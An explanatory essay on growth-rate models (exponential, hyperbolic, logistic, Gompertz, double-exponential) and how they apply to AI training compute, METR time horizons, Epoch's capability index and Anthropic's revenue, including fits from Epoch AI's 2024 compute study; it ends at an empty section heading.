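# Growth-rate models for AI compute, capability and revenue, and what they imply for extrapolating trends

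## Growth rates, doubling times and the three quantities measured

A growth-rate model is a rule for how fast a quantity grows at each size it reaches. Anyone who extrapolates a trend in artificial intelligence uses such a rule, even if they only extend a line on a chart with a ruler. The choice of rule depends on whether a quantity that triples this year can be expected to triple in a year again once it is a hundred times larger.

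A quantity that triples every year grows a hundredfold in a little over four years. To triple again the year after that, it has to add two hundred times its original size, compared with twice its original size in the first year. A company with a hundred times the sales may be running out of customers, but an industry with a hundred times the computing hardware may also have far more money and better tools for getting more. Both are plausible for AI, so we need data to judge whether growth can continue at the same rate, and a few terms to describe the data.

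### Four ways to state the same growth

Absolute growth is the amount a quantity adds in a period, such as chips per quarter or dollars per year. The relative growth rate is absolute growth divided by current size. The growth factor per year is next year's size divided by this year's, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current relative growth rate. For a yearly growth factor F:

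- relative growth rate = ln F per year
- doubling time = ln 2 / ln F years
- orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year = log₁₀ F

A quantity that doubles every four months doubles three times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Its relative growth rate is ln 8, or about 2.1 per year. This rate produces an eightfold rise because it applies at every moment to a size that is itself growing, like compound interest. News reports may call the same growth "700%" because the increase is seven times the original amount.

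Changes in doubling time are easy to misread because a small one can mean a large change in annual growth. Shortening the doubling time from four months to three raises growth from 8x a year to 16x.

### Log scales, and plotting the rate against size

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. If a quantity starts at X₀ and grows exponentially, meaning by a constant factor F each year, its size after t years is X₀·Fᵗ. The logarithm of that size is log X₀ + t·log F, so exponential growth appears on a log scale as a straight line with slope log F. The line bends upward if doubling times get shorter and downward if they get longer.

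Such bends are hard to judge by eye. On a logarithmic chart that spans six orders of magnitude, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only 5% of the chart's height.

A more direct check is to compute the relative growth rate between neighbouring data points, (ln X₂ − ln X₁)/(t₂ − t₁), and plot it against the size of the quantity. If the plot is flat, the rate does not depend on size and growth is exponential. If it slopes up or down, the rate rises or falls as the quantity grows, and a straight-line fall towards zero suggests a ceiling.

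When the data are a single series that grows over time, a fall in the growth rate could be due to the quantity's size or to something that happened that year, such as a chip shortage. With data on many companies, one can separate the two by comparing the growth of companies of different sizes in the same year. This isn't possible for the world's stock of AI chips, because there is only one.

### Compute

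"Compute" covers three measures that grow at different speeds. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's newest figures, in *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). An earlier Epoch AI summary gave a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x.

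Installed compute is the capacity of all the AI chips in use at a given time. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* measures each in units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, based on its peak rate of 8-bit operations per second. The running total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI published the database. Epoch AI estimates that installed compute has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022.

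New capacity, the compute that chip sales add to that stock in a given period, is growing 2.5x a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. This is consistent with the stock's higher growth rate because the two figures average over different years. If sales kept growing 2.5x a year, older chips would soon be a tiny share of the stock, and the stock would eventually grow 2.5x a year too. Training compute can grow faster than both for a while because developers can use more of the available chips for one run and train for longer.

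A growth rate for "AI hardware" also means little without knowing what the hardware is supposed to do. In a November 2026 data insight, summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jason Li found that 8-bit compute capacity had grown 2.6x in a year, while capacity for agentic inference (running trained models on tasks with many steps) had grown 4.6x. The second measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

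### Capability

Nobody can count capability the way one counts chips, and the two measures that analysts use most go about it quite differently.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score drawn from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index puts the number at 41. One benchmark alone is no good for a long trend, because models soon approach full marks and the score has nowhere left to go. The statistical method, set out first in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and in its current form in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, resembles one that educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams:

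expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. A computer fits all the C, D and α values together to match the table of known scores as closely as possible. The fit gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so a model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

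Those scores have no natural zero point or unit, so Epoch AI sets both by convention, fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score on this scale has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out.

Because of this convention, ECI has no meaningful relative growth rate. A gain of 14 points on a score near 160 looks like 9% growth, but the same gain would look like 23% if Epoch AI lowered both anchors by 100. Epoch AI says that absolute slopes mean nothing here, though a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress.

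METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. METR then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore measures the tasks' difficulty by how long they take people, and the agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes.

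The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current suite. The version released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those 31. With that version, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 (interval 107 to 161 days), and faster growth when it counts only from 2024. METR has since corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements, so the last digits of these figures are unreliable.

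Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend through them. In the same release, GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes (interval 117 to 480), and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out three and a half months later, has one of 320 minutes (170 to 729). The central values give growth of 1.5x between the two, but comparing opposite ends of the intervals gives a range from a fall of two thirds to a sixfold rise. This range overstates the uncertainty, since both models faced many of the same tasks and share some of the error. Still, a plot of growth rate against size built from pairs like this one would be mostly noise.

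Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero, so they can meaningfully double, unlike ECI scores. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the question of whether capability growth is exponential is malformed. METR's success curve has nearly the same form as the ECI formula, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability. Linear growth in ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and the two charts show the same trend on different vertical scales.

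The numbers fit this reading rather well. When ECI launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, according to Epoch AI. At that exchange rate 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or 7x a year, and METR's 131 days also comes to about 7x. (The exchange rate was rough to begin with, so the closeness is partly luck.)

The essay also points out that Claude Opus 4.6 has more than double the time horizon of Opus 4.5, so if capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers up to Opus 4.5. This odd result is a good reason to distrust the phrase "exponential growth in capability" when nobody names the measure. It is less of a problem for forecasts of the horizon itself, because someone who wants to know when models will complete week-long programming tasks can work in hours without defining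 capability.

### Revenue

Revenue is measured in dollars, a scale with a zero and a unit, but fast-growing companies usually quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for instance last month's revenue times twelve. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a run rate of about $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, so it rose about ninefold in ten months.

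Growth was slower than this average in the last three of those months. The run rate had already passed $65 billion by the end of July, so it rose by only about 25% after that. Anthropic also warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

A run rate is a company's current pace of sales, expressed per year, while the revenue in its accounts is the total it earned over a period. The two differ widely when growth is fast. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the company's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, which is about half its run rate at the end of that year. The run rate reflects a change in pace sooner, but it is based on a short period of sales and assumes that those sales will repeat. That assumption matters for Anthropic because most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay per use and can cut back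 at any time.

The table puts the current figures into common units. The last column applies the opening question to each of them.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow a hundredfold at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5x | 5.2 months | 2.9 years |
| Installed compute | 3.3x | 7 months | 3.9 years |
| New capacity | 2.5x | 9 months | 5 years |
| ECI, best score | 14 points | undefined | undefined |
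| METR 50% time horizon | 7x | 4.3 months | 2.4 years |
| Anthropic's run rate | 14x (ninefold in ten months) | 3.2 months | 1.7 years |

A hundredfold rise in Anthropic's run rate would mean about $8 trillion a year by the summer of 2028. Most readers will reasonably reject that figure, but they then need a different growth model and a rough estimate of the run rate at which growth starts to slow.

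### Telling growth models apart

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better. An exponential needs two adjustable numbers, a starting size and a rate. Add a third, which lets the rate rise or fall with size, and the curve can do everything the exponential did and more, so a closer fit proves little by itself. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) charges for the extra freedom:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

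Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n the number of data points, and L the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better. With 14 data points, the number of models in METR's January release, a third parameter adds ln 14, or about 2.6, to the score. It therefore lowers the score overall only if it makes the data nearly four times as probable.

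BIC has two weaknesses when applied to AI trends. First, it treats data points as independent, but successive AI models face the same tasks and build on each other's methods. The data therefore contain less information than the same number of independent points would, and a curve's advantage in BIC can look more decisive than it is. Second, BIC evaluates a curve only over the range of the data. The early part of an S-shaped logistic curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the early data produce very different ceilings. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to time horizons. Two curves can have almost the same BIC today but give forecasts for 2030 that differ by orders of magnitude.

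An out-of-sample test is closer to what a forecaster needs. The analyst fits each model to the data up to some date, then scores its predictions against the later data. For growing quantities, it makes sense to measure the error as a ratio, so that predicting two hours when the answer was four counts the same as predicting twenty when it was forty. A model that fits noise in the early data tends to do badly on this test.

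When a trend in an AI measure is tested against hidden later data, that data can still influence the fit, because earlier scores get revised. METR reports that when it changed its task suite in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Epoch AI fits all ECI scores jointly, so new results can shift the scores of old models. A strict test would use the scores as they stood on the cut-off date. It would also need a long stretch of later data, since predicting two doublings correctly is very weak evidence that a curve will predict the next ten.

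## The main growth laws and how they diverge

Most of the growth models that forecasters apply to AI are versions of one equation:

dX/dt = kX^r

In the equation dX/dt = kX^r, X is the size of the quantity, dX/dt is its absolute growth rate, k is a constant, and r is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by X gives the relative growth rate, kX^(r−1). If r is 1, the relative growth rate is k at every size. If r is 0.9, it falls by about a fifth each time X grows tenfold, and if r is 1.1, it rises by about a quarter.

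Suppose a quantity triples this year. Once it is a hundred times larger, it will grow about 2x a year if r is 0.9 and about 5.7x a year if r is 1.1.

### Solving the equation

To find X at each date, move everything that involves X to one side, which gives X^(−r) dX = k dt. Integrating both sides from the start, when the size is X₀, gives:

- for r = 1: X(t) = X₀·e^(kt)
- for any other r: X(t) = [X₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1−r))

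When r is below 1, the term in square brackets rises steadily and X grows roughly as a power of time. Growth is linear when r = 0, roughly quadratic when r = ½, and roughly proportional to the tenth power of time when r = 0.9. Such growth never stops and can be fast for a long time, but every exponential eventually overtakes it.

When r is above 1, the factor 1 − r is negative, so the bracket shrinks and reaches zero on a definite date. The power outside the bracket is negative too, and X goes to infinity as the bracket goes to zero. The date is

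tₛ = 1 / ((r − 1)·g₀)

where g₀ is the relative growth rate at the start. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. A quantity that starts out tripling every year has g₀ = ln 3, or about 1.1, so it reaches infinity after 0.9 years if r is 2, after 9.1 years if r is 1.1, and after 91 years if r is 1.01.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on AI systems that help to build their successors, Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The model will stop fitting before then. He still thinks a hyperbola can be the best simple description of a stretch of history. His example is the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 study of the last million years, in which the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size (r = 2). That pattern ended when population growth began to slow in the 1960s.

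Under dX/dt = kX^r, the current doubling time changes by a constant (1 − r)·ln 2 years each year. If X is currently tripling every year, its doubling time is 7.6 months. With r = 1.1, that doubling time falls by 0.83 months a year and reaches zero after 9.1 years, while with r = 0.9 it lengthens by the same amount each year.

On a plot of relative growth rate against size, with both axes logarithmic, the equation gives a straight line of slope r − 1.

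### Doublings that each take 10% less time

Forecasters sometimes describe acceleration without giving an equation. One version of the forecast for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, assumed that each doubling of METR's time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal worked out that this describes a hyperbola.

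Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months. The next takes 3.6 months, then 3.24, and so on. The time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

4·(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 4/0.1 = 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 40 months.

Comparing two successive doublings gives the growth exponent r. At each stage of the second doubling, the quantity is twice as large as at the same stage of the first, so its relative growth rate is 2^(r−1) times as high. The second doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, then 2^(1−r) = 0.9, so r = 1 + log₂(1/0.9), or about 1.15.

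*AI 2027* started from a time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, so its curve reaches infinity after 45 months. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number, because the formula raises a negative number to a fractional power for dates after the curve reaches infinity.

A further objection was that the date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each later doubling shortens. A curve starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would still reach infinity after 45 months. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the arithmetic but argues that a test that changes the starting horizon should also change the first doubling time. If doublings get easier as the horizon grows, AI with a tiny horizon should have a long doubling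 time.

In the equation, the forecasters would hold k fixed and let g₀ fall. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below fifteen minutes, and each of those extra doublings takes longer than the one after it, so the singularity comes after roughly 160 years. The forecasters seem to me to be consistent here, but that doesn't justify the 10%.

When growth becomes infinite depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4 months, growth becomes infinite after 80 months with a 5% reduction per doubling, but after about 13 months with a 30% reduction.

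In the group's newer model, the median estimate is that each doubling takes 8% less effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) than the one before. Because the model measures doublings in effective compute instead of months, it reaches the singularity at a particular level of effective compute, and the date depends on how fast effective compute grows. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the constant percentage against his own sense of how hard tasks are. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling, while comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. A single hyperbola has one constant percentage, so it can't match both. AI Futures Project kept the hyperbola because no similarly simple function fitted those intuitions better.

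### Faster than exponential without a singularity

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats shrinking doubling times as the usual requirement for a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid climb to superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues describe hyperbolic growth as growth whose rate increases with size, and say its characteristic property is reaching infinity in finite time. Shrinking doubling times always lead to such a singularity under the growth law dX/dt = kX^r, where they occur when r is above 1, but Ord shows that they need not under other growth laws.

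His test starts from an arbitrary law, dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) stays positive. Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time to climb from A₀ to infinity is

tₛ = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, the curve has a singularity on that date. If it is infinite, the curve eventually passes every finite level but never becomes infinite. Equivalently, the curve has a singularity if and only if all its future doubling times add up to a finite total. Doubling times can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite total, as with 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ….

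Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A log A

The relative growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A grows, so growth is superexponential. But there is no singularity, because the time needed to reach size A is the integral of 1/(A log A), which is log(log A) and also rises without limit. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), so log A grows exponentially and A grows double-exponentially. On a plot of relative growth rate against log A, this law is a rising straight line, whereas hyperbolic growth curves upward.

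Such growth can be fast even without a singularity. A quantity that follows this law, starts at 2 and first doubles after four months reaches 16 after eight months, 256 after twelve and 65,536 after sixteen. By month 36 it has doubled 511 times, while a quantity under the 10% rule with the same first doubling time has doubled about 22 times. The second quantity, which grows hyperbolically, overtakes the first only in an unmeasurably short instant before month 40.

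*Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models* (2016) uses a more general law, dz/dt = μz(log z)^γ, to show where singularities begin to occur. Any γ above 1 produces a singularity, and γ = 1 gives double-exponential growth. Values between 0 and 1 give slower growth that still eventually outpaces every exponential. With γ = ½, for example, the logarithm of size grows as the square of time. As Ord points out, a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third follows this kind of path if the pattern continues, although many readers of the recent literature would take those figures for hyperbolic growth.

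Hyperbolas are not the only curves that become infinite in finite time, although Genewein and colleagues write that they are. Near the singularity, solutions of dA/dt = A(log A)² grow faster than any hyperbola, while solutions of dA/dt = e^A grow more slowly than any hyperbola but still become infinite in finite time.

Economists have met the same ambiguity in hyperinflation. *Finite-time singularity in the evolution of hyperinflation episodes* (2008) reports that Mizuno and colleagues fitted double-exponential curves to prices in seven countries, including Germany in 1920–23 and Hungary in 1945–46. In their model, people expect inflation to exceed its recent rate, so the inflation rate itself grows exponentially. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* uses a law with a singularity, and notes that its curve is practically indistinguishable from a double exponential until the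 time left before the singularity is about one time step of the model.

Growth curves that fit the same AI data about equally well can give very different forecasts. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's early time horizons and found a negligible difference in fit. In the first curve, each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before, and the horizon reaches infinity by 2030. The second curve puts the horizon at a few months by then.

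More data would narrow the choice but could not settle whether a singularity lies ahead, because that depends on an integral over all sizes up to infinity. Under A log A, the growth exponent measured near A = 700 would be about 1.15, the same as under the 10% rule. After another ten-thousandfold increase in A, it would fall to 1.06. Ord therefore treats an exponent above 1 over some range as limited evidence for explosive growth.

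The choice of measure also affects these labels: ECI scores grow linearly, while time horizons grow exponentially. Squaring a measure changes its growth exponent, so if a quantity has r = 1.2, its square has r = 1.1. Taking the square or the logarithm does not move the date of a singularity, because the quantity, its square and its logarithm all go to infinity at the same time. Other changes of measure can remove the singularity. Ord's example is a machine's average time between failures, which becomes infinite when the machine's reliability reaches 100%, although nothing else about the machine need be infinite.

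### Growth towards a ceiling

The logistic equation multiplies exponential growth by a factor that shrinks as the quantity approaches a ceiling K:

dX/dt = kX(1 − X/K)

X(t) = K / (1 + (K/X₀ − 1)·e^(−kt))

The logistic curve's relative growth rate is k(1 − X/K), which falls linearly as X rises and reaches zero at the ceiling, K. The equation suits a product that spreads by word of mouth, since the share of people who haven't heard of it falls linearly as the number who have rises. At 1% of the ceiling, the relative growth rate is 1% below k. At half the ceiling, it is half of k, and absolute growth peaks.

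Gompertz growth, which takes its name from the nineteenth-century actuary Benjamin Gompertz, slows much earlier:

dX/dt = aX·ln(K/X)

X(t) = K·exp(−ln(K/X₀)·e^(−at))

Under Gompertz growth, the relative growth rate falls linearly with the logarithm of size, so each tenfold increase in size lowers the rate by the same amount. If the ceiling is a thousand times the starting size, each tenfold increase removes a third of the initial rate. Plotting the rate against size gives a falling straight line when the size axis is logarithmic and the rate axis is linear. Gompertz growth is A log A growth with the sign reversed, so the logarithm of size approaches a fixed level exponentially, whereas under A log A it moves away from one exponentially.

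A ceiling may apply to one technology rather than the whole field. If a new technology takes off as the old one levels off, total growth is a sum of S-curves, and the relative growth rate rises and falls in waves as the total increases. Suppose a new logistic curve arrives every 2.1 years with a ceiling ten times higher than the last. The total then grows tenfold every 2.1 years, which averages out to tripling every year. If each curve alone starts at a relative rate of 5 per year, the combined rate swings between about 0.15 and 2.6 per year, equivalent to annual growth of 16% and 13-fold.

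When growth is a sum of successive S-curves, the long-run trend depends entirely on the curves' heights and arrival times. If each curve multiplies the total by the same factor, the trend is exponential when the curves arrive at equal intervals, slower than exponential when the intervals lengthen, and hyperbolic when the intervals shrink by a fixed percentage. Someone who expects a new S-curve to sustain the trend therefore still needs a growth law for the series. A slowdown at the top of one curve looks the same whether or not another is coming.

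Faster-than-exponential growth can also level off. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve well before the date when the hyperbola would reach infinity. Ord models this by subtracting from f(A) a damping term that is tiny at first and eventually cancels growth. He also thinks acceleration could end sooner, because each round of AI improving AI takes some minimum time.

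### Six curves from the same start

If each curve starts at size 1 with a relative growth rate of ln 3 per year, an exponential triples every year and reaches 3⁵ = 243 after five years. For r = 1.1, the bracket in the general solution is then 1 − 0.1 × 1.0986 × 5 = 0.4507, and raising it to the power −10 gives about 2,900. For r = 0.9, the bracket is 1.5493, and its tenth power is about 80. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 1,000/(1 + 999/243), or about 196.

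The table also includes a double exponential and a Gompertz curve with the same ceiling. The double exponential follows the A log A law in different units. Its relative growth rate is ln 3 × (1 + 0.1 ln X), which initially rises at the same pace as the rate for r = 1.1.

| Growth law | Growth rate at size 100, relative to the start | Size after 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
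| Gompertz, ceiling 1,000 | 33% | 2.8 | 44 | 190 |
| r = 0.9 | 63% | 2.8 | 80 | 970 |
| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | 90% | 3.0 | 196 | 950 |
| Exponential, r = 1 | 100% | 3.0 | 243 | 19,700 |
| Double exponential | 146% | 3.2 | 1,500 | 21 million |
| Hyperbolic, r = 1.1 | 158% | 3.2 | 2,900 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

After one year the curves differ by less than 20%, far less than the uncertainty in a single METR time horizon. After five years the highest is 65 times the lowest, and the double exponential is about half the hyperbola. The hyperbola becomes infinite after 9.1 years, when the double exponential is 29 million.

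Curves that follow different growth laws can also be similar in size at a given time. After nine years, the logistic curve and the curve with r = 0.9 have almost the same value, but the logistic is growing at about 5% a year and the other at about 74%.

### Why economists call r = 1 a knife-edge

Exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1. At 0.999 the curve is a power of time, which any growing exponential eventually overtakes, and at 1.001 it reaches infinity in finite time. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. In their models r usually combines several separate effects, such as how far earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder, and these effects need not add up to exactly 1. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, made a related criticism of theories that assume constant returns to capital, calling this "a very nonrobust assumption" and a poor basis for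 growth theory.

Double-exponential growth seems even less likely, since it falls between r = 1 and every r above it. Ord replies that it seems improbable only if we assume a power law and then imagine a random value of r. Someone unsure which function governs growth might give A log A a real chance.

Ord offers one way it could arise. If there are A AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with log A because researchers benefit weakly from each other's work, their total contribution rises with A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same form on similar grounds. Ord concedes that the zone is still narrow and that slightly diminishing returns would push growth out of it. For example, multiplying A log A by A^(−0.01) is enough to make growth eventually slower than exponential.

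Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, argues more generally that assuming a model's path follows any regular form, including logistic growth, imposes at least one knife-edge condition. If so, needing such a condition is no particular reason to reject exponential growth. In another paper, Growiec argues that economists should not reject a growth model merely because it contains a knife-edge linearity. The 2010 result is still a problem for long-range forecasts, because an infinitesimal change to a parameter can overturn the long-run predictions of any of these models.

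Over a few years, however, values of r just above or below 1 give similar results. In the five-year example, r = 0.99 gives 210, r = 1 gives 243 and r = 1.01 gives 284. When a quantity grows N-fold, its relative growth rate changes by a factor of N^(r−1), so with r = 1.01 a hundredfold increase raises the rate by only 5%. An exponential is a good approximation over that range even if r is not exactly 1. At r = 1.1 the same hundredfold increase raises the rate by 58%, and an exponential forecast would be too low by a factor of twelve after five years.

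## How AI compute has grown

The fullest published test of growth laws on AI compute is a 2024 study of training compute by Epoch AI. It covers 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model counts as notable if its paper is highly cited, if it set a record on a well-known benchmark, if it matters historically, or if many people use a product built on it. The study fitted four curves to the data:

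- a simple exponential
- a kinked exponential, whose growth rate changes once, on whichever date gives the best fit
- a discontinuous exponential, which can also jump to a new level on that date
- a hyperbola

None of these curves slows gradually as the quantity grows, the way a logistic curve or growth with r below 1 does. They could therefore show a slowdown caused by size only as a kink or a jump, both of which depend on the date.

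Epoch AI scored the curves by BIC and by tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts, fits each curve to nine of them and measures its error on the tenth, repeating this until each part has been left out once. This checks how well a curve fills gaps in the data, which is a weaker test than forecasting later models from earlier ones. The study also repeated every fit on 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are random draws from the original models in which some appear several times and others not at all. A result that depends on a few unusual models will often change between samples.

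The table gives the BIC scores. Lower is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Models | Simple exponential | Kink | Jump | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 1351.9 | 1358.1 | 1361.3 | 1354.5 |
| Ten largest | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 | 276.1 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo models | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 | 261.6 |
| Language models since June 2017 | 682.7 | 693.2 | 694.8 | 693.3 |
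| Ten largest language models | 151.2 | 136.3 | 135.7 | 169.9 |

### All notable models

In the data on all notable models, the simple exponential has the best BIC, with growth of 4.1x a year, but it leads the hyperbola by only 2.7 points. The hyperbola fits the data slightly more closely, but its extra parameter adds a penalty of ln 333, or 5.8 points, and the closer fit offsets only 3.1 of them. Cross-validation slightly favours the hyperbola, which also had a better BIC than the exponential in 24% of the bootstrap samples. The data are consistent with both a constant growth rate and one that rises as compute increases.

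The main difficulty in estimating the trend is that compute varies widely between models from the same year. Epoch AI's current table of models has entries for 2017 that range from 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 4.1x a year, compute would take about nine years to grow that much. Data this scattered can leave the growth rate of a kinked exponential very uncertain. The 90% interval for its recent growth rate runs from 3.9x a year to more than 100,000x, presumably because some samples put the kink so late that only a handful of scattered models come after it.

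The best argument for acceleration comes from data outside the study's sample. Compute growth changed markedly around 2010, and Epoch AI thinks the change could be part of one smooth acceleration over a longer period, though the study did not test this.

### The ten largest models and the slowdown of 2018

The result is much clearer for frontier models, which the study defines as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. A simple exponential gives growth of 5.3x a year, and this barely changes if the cut-off is the top five or the top twenty. But adding a kink in January 2018 lowers the BIC from 239 to 201, and the kinked model scored better than the exponential in every bootstrap sample. The hyperbola has a BIC of 276 and never scored better than the exponential.

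Growth among the largest models slowed as they got bigger, but this single series isn't enough to separate the effect of size from the effect of time.

The hyperbola scores 37 points worse than the exponential, which is a larger gap than expected. A hyperbola with r just above 1 is nearly an exponential over any limited stretch of data, so the best-fitting one should score worse by no more than the penalty for its extra parameter, which is under 6 points here. Either the formula could not come that close to an exponential or the fitting procedure stopped too early. The score is good evidence against strong acceleration among the largest models, but it can't rule out an r of 1.01.

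Two of DeepMind's Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, distort the fit. In the study's data, both had far more training compute than other 2017 models, most of it used to simulate games. Because they come just before the kink, they make earlier growth look faster and later growth look slower. Excluding them raises the estimate of growth after the kink from 3.3x a year to 4.2x, with a 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x, and shrinks the kinked model's BIC lead over the simple exponential from 38 points to 21. Adding the kink then lowers the cross-validation error only from 0.53 to 0.51, so the slowdown is less certain than the BIC suggests.

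The underlying estimates have also changed. Epoch AI's current table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰. At their release they ranked fifth and tenth by training compute, well below Google's 2016 translation system GNMT, which used 6.6 × 10²¹. There would be little reason to exclude them from a new fit.

In the same table, the record for training compute rose by only a third between September 2016 and May 2018, then stayed at 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP until September 2019. Over the next six weeks it rose more than twelvefold, to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II. Individual records are noisy, but this looks more like a pause followed by a jump than a permanent slowdown.

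Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown to hardware limits. Before 2018, researchers ran experiments that were small for the hardware already available, so they could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to get. If this is right, growth slowed because researchers had used up the spare capacity, and the slowdown is weak evidence about whether another hundredfold increase in size would slow growth again.

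### How language models caught up

Language models are a clearer case of growth that was fast because it started from a low base. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer design that most of today's language models use, and May 2024, according to Epoch AI. For the ten largest language models, a trend whose growth rate changes in mid-2020 fits much better than a steady exponential, and growth after the change is 5.0x a year. Around that time, OpenAI released GPT-3 and language models became as large as the largest AI models of any kind.

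If the training compute of the largest language models grows 9.5x a year while the frontier grows 4.2x, the language models gain on the frontier by a factor of about 2.3 each year and close a tenfold gap in under three years. After that, they are the frontier, and their compute can grow only as fast as developers can assemble bigger training runs. A forecast that extrapolated 9.5x a year from mid-2020 would have been too high by a factor of 13 after four years if the true rate was 5x.

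It is unclear whether this slowdown was due to size. GPT-3 used about thirty times as much compute as the 10²² FLOP at which the frontier seems to have slowed in 2018. If the dates of both slowdowns are right, growth does not slow at a single size, and the growth of language models depended instead on how close they were to the frontier. But the interval for the language-model slowdown runs from April 2019 to December 2021, which includes the month when language models first passed 10²² FLOP, so they may have slowed at the same size as the frontier did.

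The growth rate after 2020 is also uncertain. The estimate is 5.0x a year if the fitted curve can only change slope and 6.7x if it can also jump, and the two models have almost the same BIC.

Estimates for single companies are less certain still. Epoch AI found that compute for the largest models grew about 5x a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about 7x at Meta, but OpenAI's interval runs from 2.5x to 10.2x. For Google DeepMind, a curve with a jump in 2018 has a much better BIC score than a simple exponential but a larger cross-validation error, and Epoch AI kept the exponential.

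### Training compute since the 2024 study

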